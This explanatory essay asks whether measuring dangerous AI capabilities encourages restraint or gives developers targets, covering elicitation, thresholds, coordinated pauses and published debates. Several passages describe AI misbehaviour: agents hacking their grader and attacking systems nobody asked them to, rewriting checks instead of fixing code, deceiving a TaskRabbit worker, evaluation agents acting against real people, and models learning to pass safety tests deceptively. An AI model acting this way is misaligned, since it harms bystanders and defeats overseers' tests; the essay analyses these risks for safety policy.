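# Does Measuring Dangerous AI Capabilities Lead to Restraint or Set Capability Targets?

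## How dangerous AI abilities are measured and what the results are for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research with little human help. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, as do government institutes and independent groups, and some of the results become public. People who worry about the same dangers disagree about the effects. Some think the results make developers, lawmakers and the public more careful. Others think a published result gives developers a score to raise, spreads methods for getting more out of models, and creates groups that want stronger systems.

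*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses "severe" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine abilities worth testing for, including several that are not about weapons, such as deceiving people, planning over long periods, and telling a test apart from real use. It also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to break into a hospital's network but never try until somebody asks. The dispute over restraint is mostly about tests of what a model can do.

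### Kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with an answer key. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a harmless example, which asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, when one of them is named credentials.txt. A test of dangerous abilities would ask about laboratory technique instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A held-out test is one whose tasks the testers keep from developers, so that nobody can train a model on them. Kwa and colleagues keep most of their tasks private for that reason.

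A model that can answer questions about a job may not be able to do it, so testers also set tasks for agents, which are models that can use tools and act in many steps. The model gets a computer, a goal and a limit on its effort, and a program scores the result. In one harmless task from the same collection, the model has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. This takes a skilled person 56 minutes. Tests of dangerous abilities include the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

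Kwa and colleagues at METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models, turned agent tasks into a measure that matters throughout this dispute. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however fast the model itself works.

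In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold rise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

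An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task, rather than testing the model alone. For example, testers might give a hundred people who have never repaired a bicycle an afternoon to each fix one with a broken gear. Half may use the internet, and the other half may use the internet and the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups in the number of working bicycles at the end.

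How dangerous a model appears depends a great deal on what testers measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two biology studies that show this. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean roughly one in three succeeded with the model. But a trial with 153 participants, working in a laboratory with models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

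In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model freely, looking for the worst it can do. As a harmless example, a plumber might spend a day asking a model how to fix a leaking joint. The plumber spots advice that sounds right but would flood the kitchen, rephrases questions, asks follow-up questions about the weak points, and finally judges how far someone who knew nothing about plumbing could have got with the model's help. Because the result is a judgement rather than a score, it is hard to compare across models and hard to train toward.

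These categories overlap. In Google DeepMind's game "Make-me-say", which Shevlane and colleagues describe, a model steers a conversation until an unsuspecting human says a chosen word. The game is a harmless stand-in for manipulation, and is partly an agent task and partly an experiment on people.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A low score means either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers failed to get it to show that it can. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, which involves giving the model better prompts, tools, more computation or further training.

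Suppose testers give a model 100 logic puzzles. They present each puzzle once, in plain words and without tools, and the model solves 20. Then they build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act in many steps, and they allow five attempts at each puzzle. The same model now solves 55, so its score could be reported as 20% or 55% depending on how it was tested.

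For a safety decision, the 55% score, measured with a scaffold and five attempts, is the better guide because it reflects what a determined person could get out of the model. Such a person will build the scaffold and try again after a failure. A company that relied on the 20% score would be guarding only against attackers who make little effort, though that score is a fair guide to what a casual user will get. Allowing five attempts makes sense when a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, but much less sense when one failure sets off an alarm.

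Repeated attempts help less than they would if every try had an independent chance of success. If the model had an independent 20% chance at every puzzle on every try, it would solve 1 − 0.8^5 of them, or about 67%, in five tries without a scaffold. But on real tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More tries help only with the mixed group. To get the agent to succeed at tasks it always fails, testers have to change something about the set-up, which is the skilled part of elicitation.

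Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. Nobody had measured this ability, though the model already had it. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, has observed more generally that models that fail a plain test often succeed once they have tools and a scaffold, a point that *Frontier Lag* (2026) takes up.

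The effect can also be small. When METR (2026) moved its tests from one software system to another, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and two of the five models compared did significantly worse under the new system. On a larger set of tasks, the difference for o3 almost disappeared. The gap in the invented case therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show its usual size.

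Testers who try hard to draw out a model's abilities end up building something close to what an attacker would want. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses, together with the best scaffolds available. The framework also treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people will keep finding better methods after the test. The AI Security Institute likewise ran its cyber range with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so its result describes what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

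### Thresholds and "if-then" commitments

On tests of dangerous abilities, a higher score is worse. A score has no effect unless someone has decided in advance what response it requires. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that extra safeguards, or a halt, are due. The commitment takes the form "if a model can do X, then we will do Y". Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards by measured abilities in this way.

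Suppose the puzzles stand for a dangerous ability, and a company has promised to restrict a model to vetted customers if it solves half of them. If one tester gets the model to solve 20% and another gets it to solve 55%, only the second result triggers the safeguard. The commitment is therefore only as good as the testers' efforts to elicit the ability, and a company that would prefer not to trigger the safeguard has a reason not to look too hard.

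Shevlane and colleagues discuss several ways a developer can respond when tests find a dangerous ability: tightening security around the model, limiting who may use it, changing the training method, training a smaller model instead, and delaying or pausing a training run. Developers usually report the tests and the safeguards they chose in a system card, a document they publish with the model.

### Where the practice came from and who tests now

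Testing AI models for dangerous abilities took its present form in 2023. Early that year ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. The team checked whether the models could "self-proliferate", which roughly means escape human control, earn money and run more copies of AI systems. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", published that May by Shevlane and 20 colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that test results should feed into decisions about training, release and security. It also listed ways in which testing might itself spread dangerous abilities. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November.

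Developers still test their own models. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this, because a company's own researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. It describes levels of access from "black-box", where the evaluator can do little more than send the model inputs and read its outputs, to "white-box", where the evaluator can also examine the model's inner workings.

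Government testers mostly depend on companies' goodwill. The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and in September 2026 Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the two companies might not submit new ones. The institute has also created problems for itself. During one of its cyber tests, agents with internet access acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest work until it had tightened its controls, according to its own account in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

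The American counterpart sits in the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to NIST's page on the centre, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its agreements remain voluntary. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By November 2026, though, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Results that stay inside a government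 can hardly alarm the public or give a rival company a score to beat.

### The question, and three kinds of restraint

The dispute is about whether measuring dangerous AI abilities leads to more restraint or more dangerous ability than there would be without the measurement. Restraint means a decision not to train, use or release a system that would otherwise have gone ahead, or to do so later or under tighter limits. The worry is that a measured ability becomes a capability target, which developers deliberately work to raise because it is measured.

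Most of the difficulty is in establishing what would otherwise have happened. A company that delays a model after a worrying test might have delayed it anyway because it lacked computing power. Scores may also rise after a benchmark is published simply because models are getting better at nearly everything. Before-and-after examples of both restraint and target-setting are easy to find, but on their own they are weak evidence that measurement caused the change. The same published result could also have both effects, leading a legislature to act and giving a competitor a goal.

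A company may also restrict a model's release without restricting its internal use. Suppose a company learns in March that its new model is very good at breaking into networks. It keeps the model from customers until June, but from March onward its own engineers use it to write code for the next one. A newspaper would probably report only the delay, even though the next training run may come sooner than it would have without the model.

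Most testing centers on release decisions, which leave the clearest public record. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described the current standard as a risk assessment of a single model when it is publicly deployed, and argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for catching misaligned systems.

Outsiders have more difficulty seeing how companies use AI internally. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is close to the concern that critics of measurement raise.

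Restraint in training has to come earliest, and Shevlane and colleagues called it the first line of defence. They said a sufficiently worrying result should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. This requires testing smaller or earlier models, or testing at intervals during the run. Tests on smaller models can miss abilities that emerge only at a larger scale. A test just before release comes too late to affect that model's training, though it may still affect whether the company trains the next one.

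## The case that measurement makes restraint possible

Restraint costs money, and companies and governments seldom accept that cost without some reason to think a model is dangerous. Supporters of measurement build their case on this. Nobody can enforce a rule against "too dangerous" models without a threshold that defines the term and a test to tell whether a model has crossed it.

A government could restrict AI without testing what models can do, for example by forbidding training runs above a certain amount of computing power or forbidding all new models for six months. But such rules stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, so they are harder to justify to anyone who doubts that the danger is real. Supporters of measurement can accept that a blanket ban would work if a government passed it, but they think sceptical officials will not pass one, or any other strict rule, until they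 have seen evidence of danger.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that people at the leading companies could see where the technology was heading, but AI seemed like one more consumer product to policymakers who looked only at what models could do at the time. Nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests.

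Amodei says the evidence became undeniable in 2026, especially with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability put banks and critical infrastructure at risk. He now wants outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block any model that posed unacceptable risks.

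Amodei has a stake in this debate. Anthropic built the model he cites, and because it already tests its models heavily, it would find a testing law easier to meet than a newcomer would. Still, his account fits the case for measurement, because in it a demonstrated ability persuaded more officials than the few who had been convinced by insiders' forecasts. His account also suggests that the evidence can arrive late, since he worries that the first government actions are at least a year behind the technology.

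### What outsiders learn and what builders already know

The fullest defence of publishing test results is *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023) by Paul Christiano, who then headed the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Christiano argued that sharing information about what models can and cannot do significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also draws more investment into the field. The information he had in mind included test tasks, results, and descriptions of where agents do well or badly. It also included details of agent design that might slightly improve on the state of the art, if testers could not easily separate them from the results.

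He expected the benefits to come in several ways. A company decides how well to guard a model against theft based on how much harm it thinks a thief could do, so a company that underestimates its model will spend too little on security. Even a careful company can make mistakes if, for instance, it wrongly believes that its model cannot tell a test from real use. He thought governments would respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities, unless a major accident came first. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

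He also saw two drawbacks. People who have underestimated AI may invest more in it once they learn how capable it is, and researchers may use better tests to make faster progress.

Whether a published result encourages restraint or faster development depends on who learns more from it. Christiano argued that people who work with language models every day already have a strong sense of what the models can do, so a clear public result mainly informs everyone else. An official who has only used a chatbot to draft letters may learn much more from seeing an agent break into a network than the engineer who built it. The most eager developers were also already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, money and trained researchers, so a few more enthusiasts would do little to speed them up.

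Christiano also doubted that silence would keep a useful technique hidden for long. Shevlane and colleagues used step-by-step prompting as their example. By Christiano's account, several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He said it didn't spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well.

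Overall, he estimated that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, and called the figure a "wild guess". An error of ordinary size could reverse the conclusion. If the benefits were half what he supposed and the harm three times as large, a ratio of 5 would fall to about 0.8 and sharing would do net harm, though a ratio of 10 would fall to about 1.7 and sharing would still do net good.

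The argument also assumes that developers know their models so well that a published result teaches them little, yet underestimate them enough that the result makes them more careful. These assumptions are in some tension, but both can be true, because an engineer may know exactly how well a model writes code and not know that it can recognise a test. However, when developers don't know about an ability, a published result informs them too, including any who want to make it stronger. So the argument works best for abilities that developers already follow closely, and less well for those that outside testers find first.

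Christiano had a personal stake, having helped start the testing project and encouraged it to work on dangerous abilities. He replied that he had backed the project because he already thought the benefits easily outweighed the downsides.

### What a faster day costs

Part of Christiano's confidence comes from an argument about timing. If a result published today makes people invest sooner, they will make the easy improvements sooner, and progress will be slower later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, Christiano reasoned, a small investment some years later could produce a sudden jump in what AI systems could do, just as the systems were becoming dangerous. He called this store of untapped improvement an "overhang".

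He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day, through better agents, would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. By then, safety researchers would have realistic systems to study, and governments would be paying more attention.

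Speeding up by a day loses one day of preparation now and regains r days later, each worth v times as much as a day now, so the net value in present days is rv − 1. Christiano's guesses of r = 0.5 and v = 2 give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, because the half day regained is worth as much as the day lost. If no time is regained (r = 0), the net value is −1. If r = 0.9 and v is still 2, it is +0.8, so speeding up would help.

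| Value of a later day | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| v = 2 | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| v = 4 | −1 | +1 | +2.6 |

Across the values of r that Christiano found reasonable, the result therefore ranges from losing a whole day to gaining most of one, even with v held at 2. The calculation shows that acceleration may do much less harm than it appears to, but not that it is harmless. Christiano did not claim more than this. He was unsure whether earlier investment did net harm, but leaned towards thinking it did some. A ratio of 5 to 10 also implies some harm.

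Christiano's guess about v has since gained some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei has an interest in this view, since he heads a company that did not slow down in 2023, but it agrees with Christiano's prediction about the value of later time.

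But v compares the value of later days with that of present ones, and a day lost to a result published in December 2026 is already one of the valuable later days Christiano had in mind. Unless days further on are more valuable still, v is now closer to 1, and every entry in that row of the table is negative. r has probably fallen too, because Christiano expected more time to come back in areas with little investment, where spending could still grow easily, and agents are no longer such an area.

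r could even be below zero. Some people think that acceleration feeds on itself, so that a day gained now leads to further days gained later. Christiano knew this objection and thought the previous ten years of AI pointed the other way. But Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. If a day gained now brings forward better research tools, and those tools cost the world another half a day of preparation, then r = −0.5. With v at 2, the net value is −2.

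All of this makes acceleration more harmful but doesn't change the value of the information. Somebody who accepts it can still favour publishing a result, but needs to expect a larger benefit from it than Christiano expected in 2023.

### Whether agents are a safe design

Another reason Christiano didn't worry much about faster progress on agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. His example was AutoGPT, a program that gave a language model a goal to work through in steps. Such a system splits a job into pieces that people can understand. The model chooses each step by estimating what a human would do, so it should avoid plans that people would find unacceptable.

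If agents relied more on scaffolds, developers could also reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he thought less likely to deceive their makers. He even thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

Reinforcement learning undermines this premise. A model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. For example, if a model is asked to repair a program and rewarded when the program passes its checks, it can earn the same reward by rewriting the checks as by repairing the fault. Unless the developer adds something to the reward, it does not favour steps a human would approve of or reasoning a human could follow.

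One reader raised this objection soon after the essay appeared, predicting that developers would train agents on whole tasks in complicated environments. Christiano replied that he expected such training to make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked. Developers have since made reinforcement learning central to training their strongest models.

The hope about reward hacking has fared badly too. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. This was serious cheating by agents, and it happened while people were still arguing about how to control them, though it does not prove that reinforcement learning was the cause.

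The case for sharing information can hold even if agents aren't safe. Christiano arrived at his ratio of 5 to 10 for information about AI abilities in general, before adding anything for the safety of agents. The benefits he listed come from officials and developers knowing what models can do, which they need to know even more if agents are dangerous.

Christiano was close to indifferent about speeding up agents partly because he thought the design was safe. Anyone who thinks it dangerous should count faster progress on agents as a harm. This concern applies most to the details of agent design that he was willing to share, because they help a builder more than a score alone does.

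### Cotra's survey

Christiano believed that most researchers who think about AI safety favoured sharing such information, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a relevant community was mostly opposed. He had no figures, but Ajeya Cotra, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had collected some by early September 2023.

Cotra wanted to pay researchers to better measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which is that when many people could each take a step alone, the most optimistic is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it harmful. So she wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI, and tried to include the main schools of thought.

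She told them she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought the benefits outweighed this, because good measurements could convince people that such systems were close, if they were, and could support precautions tied to measured abilities.

Thirty people replied. The main question was whether the grants would do good or harm overall, leaving aside what else Cotra could do with her time and money. Twenty-five answered positive or leaning positive, one leaned negative, nobody chose plain "negative", and four had no idea. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea and 11 torn.

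Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, a narrow majority, 25 of the 47, would still have been in favour.

More seriously, Cotra chose the 47 people herself. One reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, and her message opened by saying what she wanted to launch. The replies were not anonymous, so people who hoped for a grant had a reason to be agreeable. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, which made his evaluation team ineligible for the money. The survey is therefore not a fully independent check on his essay.

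The survey asked about grants for measuring real-world abilities of many kinds, not just dangerous ones. One respondent who favoured the grants was even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, which seemed less likely to help improve models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but worried about where the money would go. Spending $5 million to train leading models on a large variety of games seemed bad to him, but he thought training runs costing less than $1 million were probably fine. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "no idea" and doubted that anyone had a workable plan for acting on bad news.

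Open Philanthropy went ahead with the grants. In a later call for proposals, it warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them, partly because models already scored at or near the maximum on some relevant benchmarks. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, its scores can't be used to distinguish a model that has just crossed a threshold from one far beyond it.

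### From a test result to a pause

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a way to turn a bad result at one company into restraint at all of them.

Alaga and Schuett propose that testers check the most capable models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer would stop training it and hold back its release. The developer would also stop work on similar models, restrict access to any that customers are already using, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer would then work out why the model failed and add safeguards. Work would resume only when the models meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the level that triggered the pause.

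Suppose four companies hire the same auditor, who finds that a half-trained model at one of them can break into a simulated power station. All four stop training models of that kind. The company with the dangerous model has less to fear from stopping because its rivals have stopped too. All four also have a reason to share safety methods, since a dangerous finding at one company halts the others.

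Fear of stopping alone is a large part of the problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI development as a game in which two firms each choose a speed, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Before any disaster, each firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does, so a firm that stops alone falls behind.

An open letter in 2023 asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Unlike the letter, a test result gives every company the same specific reason to stop at the same time, but it cannot show each company that the others have stopped. To verify that, Amodei proposes outside evaluators who work inside each company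 with the access of an employee.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, in which companies pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, hand the decision to a shared auditor, or obey a law. They like the voluntary version least and think the shared auditor is the most promising for now, with a legal requirement to follow eventually. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 98% agreed that developers should test for dangerous abilities, and 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

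"Sufficiently" is hard to define, and Alaga and Schuett did not try to say where the threshold should lie. They also acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence yet for the benefits of their scheme, and they foresaw several ways it could go wrong. A developer could avoid a pause by training dangerous models to pass the tests instead of making them safer. A leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. If companies spent the pause refining their methods on small models, abilities could jump when large training runs resumed.

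American competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead thinks a company runs little legal risk if it pauses on its own, a great deal if it formally agrees with competitors to pause, and something in between if it shares an auditor with them. The commitments, notices to rivals, compliance checks and penalties for cheating that would make a pause hold would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

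Safety may not be an accepted defence either. The Supreme Court rejected that defence when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Anthropic asked regulators as early as 2024 to say which kinds of safety cooperation were lawful, according to Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, the White House and six companies reached an accord with voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

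Congress could remove most of the legal problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that such a law is coming soon. Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In November, however, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. It instead proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

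## The case that measurement gives developers something to aim at

Officials who want to know when a model becomes dangerous need tests with a clear score and tasks that range from easy to very hard. Shevlane and colleagues asked for both, so that researchers could follow progress towards a danger threshold. Engineers who want a stronger model need much the same tests to see which tasks it still fails. Because of this overlap, critics of measurement think developers, investors and rival companies will get more use out of the tests than officials will.

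Shevlane and colleagues make much of this case in a section on the hazards of testing. Their argument carries some weight because they wanted more testing, and because the group included Christiano and employees of the companies whose behaviour worried them. They concluded that testers should be careful about what they share, but still called testing a priority.

### What testers can give away

Shevlane and colleagues name four things that could spread dangerous abilities or speed up their development: evaluation results, test datasets, elicitation techniques, and models that testers have trained to be dangerous.

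A result can give developers a target without any technical detail, by showing that something works. Shevlane and colleagues worried that published results could spur spending on weapons programmes, cyberattacks or digital repression. They repeated a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

Suppose a government is considering a $50 million programme to attack foreign power grids with AI. Success would be worth $200 million to it, but its advisers put the chance of success at 10%. The expected return is $20 million, less than the programme would cost, so the government doesn't start it. Then a testing group publishes a surprising result, and the advisers raise their estimate to 60%. The expected return is now $120 million and the programme goes ahead, although nobody in the government has learned how to do anything new. A less surprising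 result that moved the estimate from 10% to 15% would have raised the expected return to only $30 million, and the government still wouldn't have started the programme.

Datasets are more directly useful, because anyone who has a collection of hard questions with expert answers can train a model on it. How much the model learns depends on the collection. If the tasks cover only a small part of a field, the model may memorise the answers and get no better at anything else. Its higher score would then mislead officials, but the training wouldn't have made it more dangerous.

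Developers can also train a model to look safer than it is. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they ran on the road. They add that a developer could cause the same problem without cheating. If it discards every model that fails a safety test, it will gradually favour training methods whose models pass, including any models that have learned to deceive the testers.

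The concern with elicitation techniques is that a prompt, a way of setting up a training task, or a well-chosen set of examples that works on one model will often work on similar ones. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the most caution over techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, similarly warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share, although it treats some research on assessing dangerous abilities as a shared interest among competitors.

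*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is less concerned, arguing that joint work on evaluation is unlikely to advance the frontier directly because evaluators mostly assess systems rather than improve them. But it acknowledges that some evaluation methods include techniques for getting a system's best performance on dangerous tasks. This exception may be large. In the invented logic-puzzle example, the scaffold and extra attempts that raised a model's score from 20% to 55% gave the tester a better measurement, and would also have given a company a better product.

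The last item on the list is the trained model itself, since testers sometimes train a model to be dangerous in order to study it. Shevlane and colleagues were less concerned about work that followed standard methods than about work original enough for an academic conference to accept. They compared this original work to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and thought the AI work might need very high security.

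They also worried that the tests themselves could cause harm. The team that tested GPT-4 used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In the extreme case, a badly run test of whether a model can escape and copy itself could let it do so.

### A score to raise

Some of the sharpest doubts among people who work on AI safety concern benchmarks of machine-learning research, which measure how well a model can do an AI researcher's work. The doubters ask who would use the score. Legislators seem unlikely to need it to write laws, but a company that wants AI systems to do its research would want to know exactly where they fall short.

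A good test helps such a company even if nobody trains on its tasks, because engineers can use it to choose between ways of building a model. Suppose one training recipe produces a model that solves 50% of the relevant tasks, and another produces one that solves 53%. If the engineers test each model on a random sample of 100 tasks, luck affects the scores enough that the better recipe comes out ahead only about two-thirds of the time. With 2,000 tasks each, it comes out ahead about 97% of the time. Engineers make many such choices, and the gains add up.

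A held-out test helps engineers much less. The testers may run it once, when a model is nearly finished, and the engineers cannot use it to compare hundreds of training recipes along the way.

Defenders of these benchmarks say that developers already have internal tests, so a public benchmark mainly lets everyone else learn what the companies know. They also doubt that a shortage of benchmarks is holding back AI progress, and if it isn't, one more makes almost no difference. They think officials especially need to know whether a model can do AI research, because such a model could shorten the time until every other dangerous ability arrives. It might also improve itself faster than anyone can control. Some defenders add that many people in the technology industry still regard AI as a fad, and that only hard evidence will persuade them otherwise. Critics answer that sceptics who are persuaded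 may well invest in AI.

The reply about internal tests is strong but incomplete. If a company can already measure how well its models do research, a public benchmark gives it little help in choosing between training recipes. But internal tests cover only the company's own models, while a public benchmark also shows how far ahead its rivals are, which can matter just as much to what it does next.

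The reply also creates a problem for whoever funds the benchmark. *What's the deal with evals*, a short forum post from early 2025, argues that charities should not fund tests that companies would build anyway, because that does the companies' work for them. If the companies would not have built the test, the charity has given them something new. In either case, the charity needs to show that the public gains more than the developers do. According to the post, this is hard to show because people cannot resist trying to raise a score they see on a chart, so every new test encourages companies to improve. The post asks readers to point out mistakes in this argument.

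### Which abilities companies want more of

This worry is stronger for some capabilities than for others. No ordinary customer will pay for a model that is better at making biological weapons, and a company whose model helped someone make one would face ruin. So when an AI company uses a weapons test to change its model, it has good commercial reasons to push the score down. But it has reason to raise the score on a test of automated AI research, because it can use a model that does research well to help build the next one.

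Cyberattack skills are somewhere between the two. Companies don't want customers breaking into hospitals, but they do want models that understand software deeply, and finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Testers can also accidentally give companies a reason to train models to hack, by including hacking tasks in a general measure of ability that companies like to boast about. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could raise their models' time horizons by training on cybersecurity contests.

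Biology tests differ in a similar way. An ordinary company has no commercial reason to improve a model's score on a test that asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily. But drug companies would gladly pay for a model that can work out why a laboratory experiment failed, and testers may measure that skill as a stand-in for the dangerous one because the test is safer to publish. The more harmless a stand-in looks, the more likely it is that some company has a good commercial reason to improve the score.

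The argument from profit applies only to companies. A government with a weapons programme, or a criminal group with an open model, may want abilities that no company could sell. For biological weapons, the danger is therefore mostly that results, datasets and methods will reach such governments or groups. The worry about capability targets is strongest for automated AI research, where the danger comes mostly from the developers.

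Some tests give developers a score that everyone should want them to raise. One person who replied to *What's the deal with evals* had built eight tests and sorted them by what would happen if developers trained for them. One test was a game that a model would have to learn to deceive people to do well at. Training for a test of generalisation would make models more capable, which the builder counted as somewhat harmful. But a model that did well on other tests would resist disinformation or invent fewer facts.

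### Rivals who find that they are behind

Shevlane and colleagues treated competition as a separate hazard, and described two ways sharing results could make developers less careful. A company that sees a rival's results before release learns what the rival is about to sell, and may rush out its own product. A high score on a hacking test also suggests that the rival's model is strong overall, because models that do well on dangerous tasks tend to do well on others. A company that finds itself behind may try to catch up by spending less time on safety.

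For example, a company might plan ten weeks of safety testing for a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, then hear in the second week that a rival's unreleased model solves 70%. The company might then cut the remaining tests and release its model a month early.

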